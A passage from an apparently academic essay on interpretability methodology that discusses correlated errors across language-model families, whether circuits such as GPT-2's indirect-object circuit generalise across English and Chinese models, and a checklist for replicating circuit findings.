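Models from different developers also resemble one another when nobody suspects a direct link. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. Among the 25 models in the main comparison, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly described it as a river, with a smaller group of answers about a weaver.

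Jiang and colleagues point out that randomly paired answers, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, aren't a fair comparison. Two descriptions of the same phone case will share a subject whoever writes them. Human answers to the same requests would be a better baseline. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that used one and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources or model-written training text may be the cause, but they can't test either because the developers keep their training details private.

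Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are related than shared right answers, since competent models will agree on the right answers whatever their origins. Several recent studies measure how strongly errors correlate between models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images. *SynthAVE* (2026) compares 21 configurations of models that grade other models' output. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasting models from four families.

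| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 0.68 (same model) | 0.40 |

In all three studies, changing families lowers the correlation by less than half. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a regression on a larger set of 349 models. When two models from different companies with different base architectures were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 40% of the time. For models that shared both a company and an architecture, the rate was about 54%. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%.

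Difficult questions could explain part of this, because all models are more likely to get them wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checked this with nine judges from seven families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of models they count as about 2.2 independent voters. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty as Kohli measured it explains little of the correlation. But the measure was disagreement among human annotators, which would miss questions that are easy for people and hard for models.

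Another possible cause is an error in the answer key. Two accurate models will then both give the true answer, and a researcher will record a shared error. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures.

The highest figure is also the least reliable. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. If half the events happened and two forecasters chose their probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the variance of the outcome would be 1/4 and that of each forecast 1/12. The correlation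 between their errors would be

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two forecasters who know nothing and have never communicated would score almost the same as these models.

None of these correlations can be used as r in a circuit study. They measure whether two models fail on the same questions, while r measures how much more alike a circuit is within a family than across families. Models could also make the same mistake through different circuits. Still, counting developers means assuming that models from different laboratories are independent by default, and the error studies make that assumption hard to justify.

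### Whether shared web text is part of the claim

Some features of shared web text do not weaken a claim about "language models in general", because the claim already assumes models trained on text with those features. Any large collection of human writing contains stories and repeated names, and a model trained without them would hardly be the kind of model the claim is about. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction. It predicts that properties that come from stories will persist in future models, because nobody has a reason to remove stories from the training text, but that limitations that come from the current kind of tokenizer may disappear when developers adopt another.

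But two laboratories that both use Common Crawl share particular pages as well as human language, so their models are trained on the same duplicated passages, page layouts and chatbot-written articles. If one of these produced the circuit, a language model trained on other human writing would lack it. Researchers can test this by comparing models trained on different documents, ideally in different languages.

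*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* suggests that researchers could also establish general claims about models by reasoning instead of testing more of them. For a circuit, that would mean proving that a transformer of a given kind has no other efficient way to do the task. Such a proof wouldn't depend on how the tested models are related, but it would have to rule out every alternative circuit, including ones nobody has thought of.

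### Independent investigators

If one team runs one flawed pipeline on six model families, it can repeat the same artefact in all six, even if the models are perfectly independent. A search that always returns the highest-scoring head will return one in every model. An intervention that disables seven query heads when the researcher thinks it disables one will exaggerate the effect in every model with the same type of attention.

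Suppose a researcher gives a 30% probability that a circuit is general, 60% that it is specific to the first model, and 10% that it is an artefact of the code. A general circuit or an artefact would appear in each new family with probability 0.9, and a model-specific circuit with probability 0.2. If the same team then finds the circuit in six new families, the model-specific explanation is almost ruled out, but the probability of an artefact rises from 10% to 25%. Testing more families won't lower it, because success is equally likely under both remaining explanations. If a second team with its own code finds the circuit once, and the artefact had only a 0.2 probability of appearing in that team's results too, the probability of an artefact falls to about 7%.

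A second team can be independent of the first to different degrees. Rerunning the first team's code catches a misreported result. Writing new code for the same method also catches programming errors, and using a different method tests whether the finding depends on the technique.

Even rerunning code is worthwhile. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability research by executing its code instead of relying on the write-up. According to one project's documentation, the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but it retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. The study also had AI agents replicate ten well-known circuits. Their instructions included the hypothesis and suggested methods, so a successful replication is weaker evidence than a rediscovery by someone who didn't know what to expect.

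The circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" has some of the best independent support. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, searched GPT-2 small again and found a circuit similar to the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had described. Their agreement makes a programming error unlikely, but it doesn't test the method of path patching, because both teams used it.

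Zhang and colleagues also studied BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and added a second method, information flow routes, which calculates how much each head contributes to the residual stream without needing a contrasting prompt. The head roles they found in BLOOM again matched those in GPT-2 small. This is evidence from another model, another team and partly another method, although the researchers knew which roles to look for.

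### The same circuit in an English and a Chinese model

The strongest positive case in the same study compares GPT-2 small, trained on English text, with CPM-distilled, trained on Chinese. The Hugging Face model card for CPM-distilled (*CPM-Generate-distill*) describes it as a distilled version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Zhiyuan Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but they come from different developers and, according to Zhang and colleagues, were trained on completely different data.

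Zhang and colleagues translated the sentences and names into Chinese with ChatGPT and had native speakers check them. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.5% of cases, and CPM-distilled did so in 84.5%. The right name was the most likely next token in 97.5% of cases for GPT-2 small and 57.5% for CPM-distilled.

Path patching identified the same sequence of steps in GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. The individual heads differ, as they should in models trained separately. The main copying heads are in layers 9 and 10 in GPT-2 small and in layers 8, 9 and 11 in CPM-distilled.

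GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled match in the main steps of the algorithm, but one component clearly differs. GPT-2 small has heads that work against the answer by lowering the score of names, and they take their input from the heads that steer attention. CPM-distilled has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name and takes its input directly from the heads that detect the repetition. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work found heads of this kind in Pythia.

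Several objections to a match between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 don't apply to this result. English web pages can't easily explain a circuit in a model trained on Chinese, and neither can a shared tokenizer or developer. The training texts are still alike in that people wrote most of them and mention the same names more than once. That similarity is a plausible cause of the circuit, and a general claim can include it.

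The shared architecture is still a rival explanation. Sun and Toneva's test scored the match between GPT-2 and Pythia low on this same task, even though both learned from English. The two results only hint that architecture matters more to this circuit than language does, because the two teams measured similarity differently.

Zhang and colleagues also give no chance baseline for the comparison between GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled. A baseline would help because some heads are apparently active in almost any task, so a researcher will find some overlap even where there is no shared circuit. In BLOOM, they measured how often each head was active in each task and correlated these frequencies between tasks. The correlation was 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the name task, and 0.48 between the English name task and an unrelated task on verb tenses. For GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled,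 which were trained separately, the matching order of the steps is better evidence than the presence of any one kind of head.

### A checklist for replication

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* sets out one research project's minimum standard. A finding must appear in a second model family, the researchers must state how they match components, and they must report what match they would expect by chance. The project counts other sizes of the same model only as a test of robustness. However, it accepts a family that differs in architecture, training data or training procedure, so a second family could pass while sharing a rival cause. Qwen3 might even pass as a replication of Qwen2.5 if a researcher counts the generations as separate families. A stricter checklist would have five items:

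1. **Fix the matching criterion beforehand.** Before looking at the second model, state whether a match means the same role, the same order of steps or something else, and what score counts as success. In the number-comparison study, the circuit appears in four of six models under one reasonable criterion and in five under another. A researcher who chooses afterwards can choose the answer. Mechanistic Validity gives a similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions that two heads write as an example of an acceptable criterion.

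2. **Measure how often a match would occur by chance.** Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads. If each had a 1% chance of meeting a loose criterion, about 12 would meet it, so finding one would mean nothing. The same search on an unrelated task or an untrained model gives a baseline. When the baseline comes from disabling random heads, one draw may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated such a control with eight more random draws and found that a surprising result in Pythia 1B came mostly from which heads the first draw had selected. It recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

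3. **Run causal tests in every model.** Similar attention patterns or vectors only identify candidates. The researcher still has to disable or replace the components in the second model and compare the effect with that of random components in the same layers, as the study of the three Qwen2.5-3B fine-tunes did. If only the first model gets this test, the paper has one circuit and several candidates.

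4. **Trace the lineage of each model.** List the starting weights, tokenizer, main text sources and any models that wrote or graded training text, and mark what is unknown. Then compare the list with the rival explanations. An unknown source of synthetic text matters for a claim about how models solve textbook problems, and much less for a claim about repeated names.

5. **Report the failures.** Name every model in which the search failed, and say whether that model could do the task at all. A model that can't compare numbers says nothing about how other models compare them.
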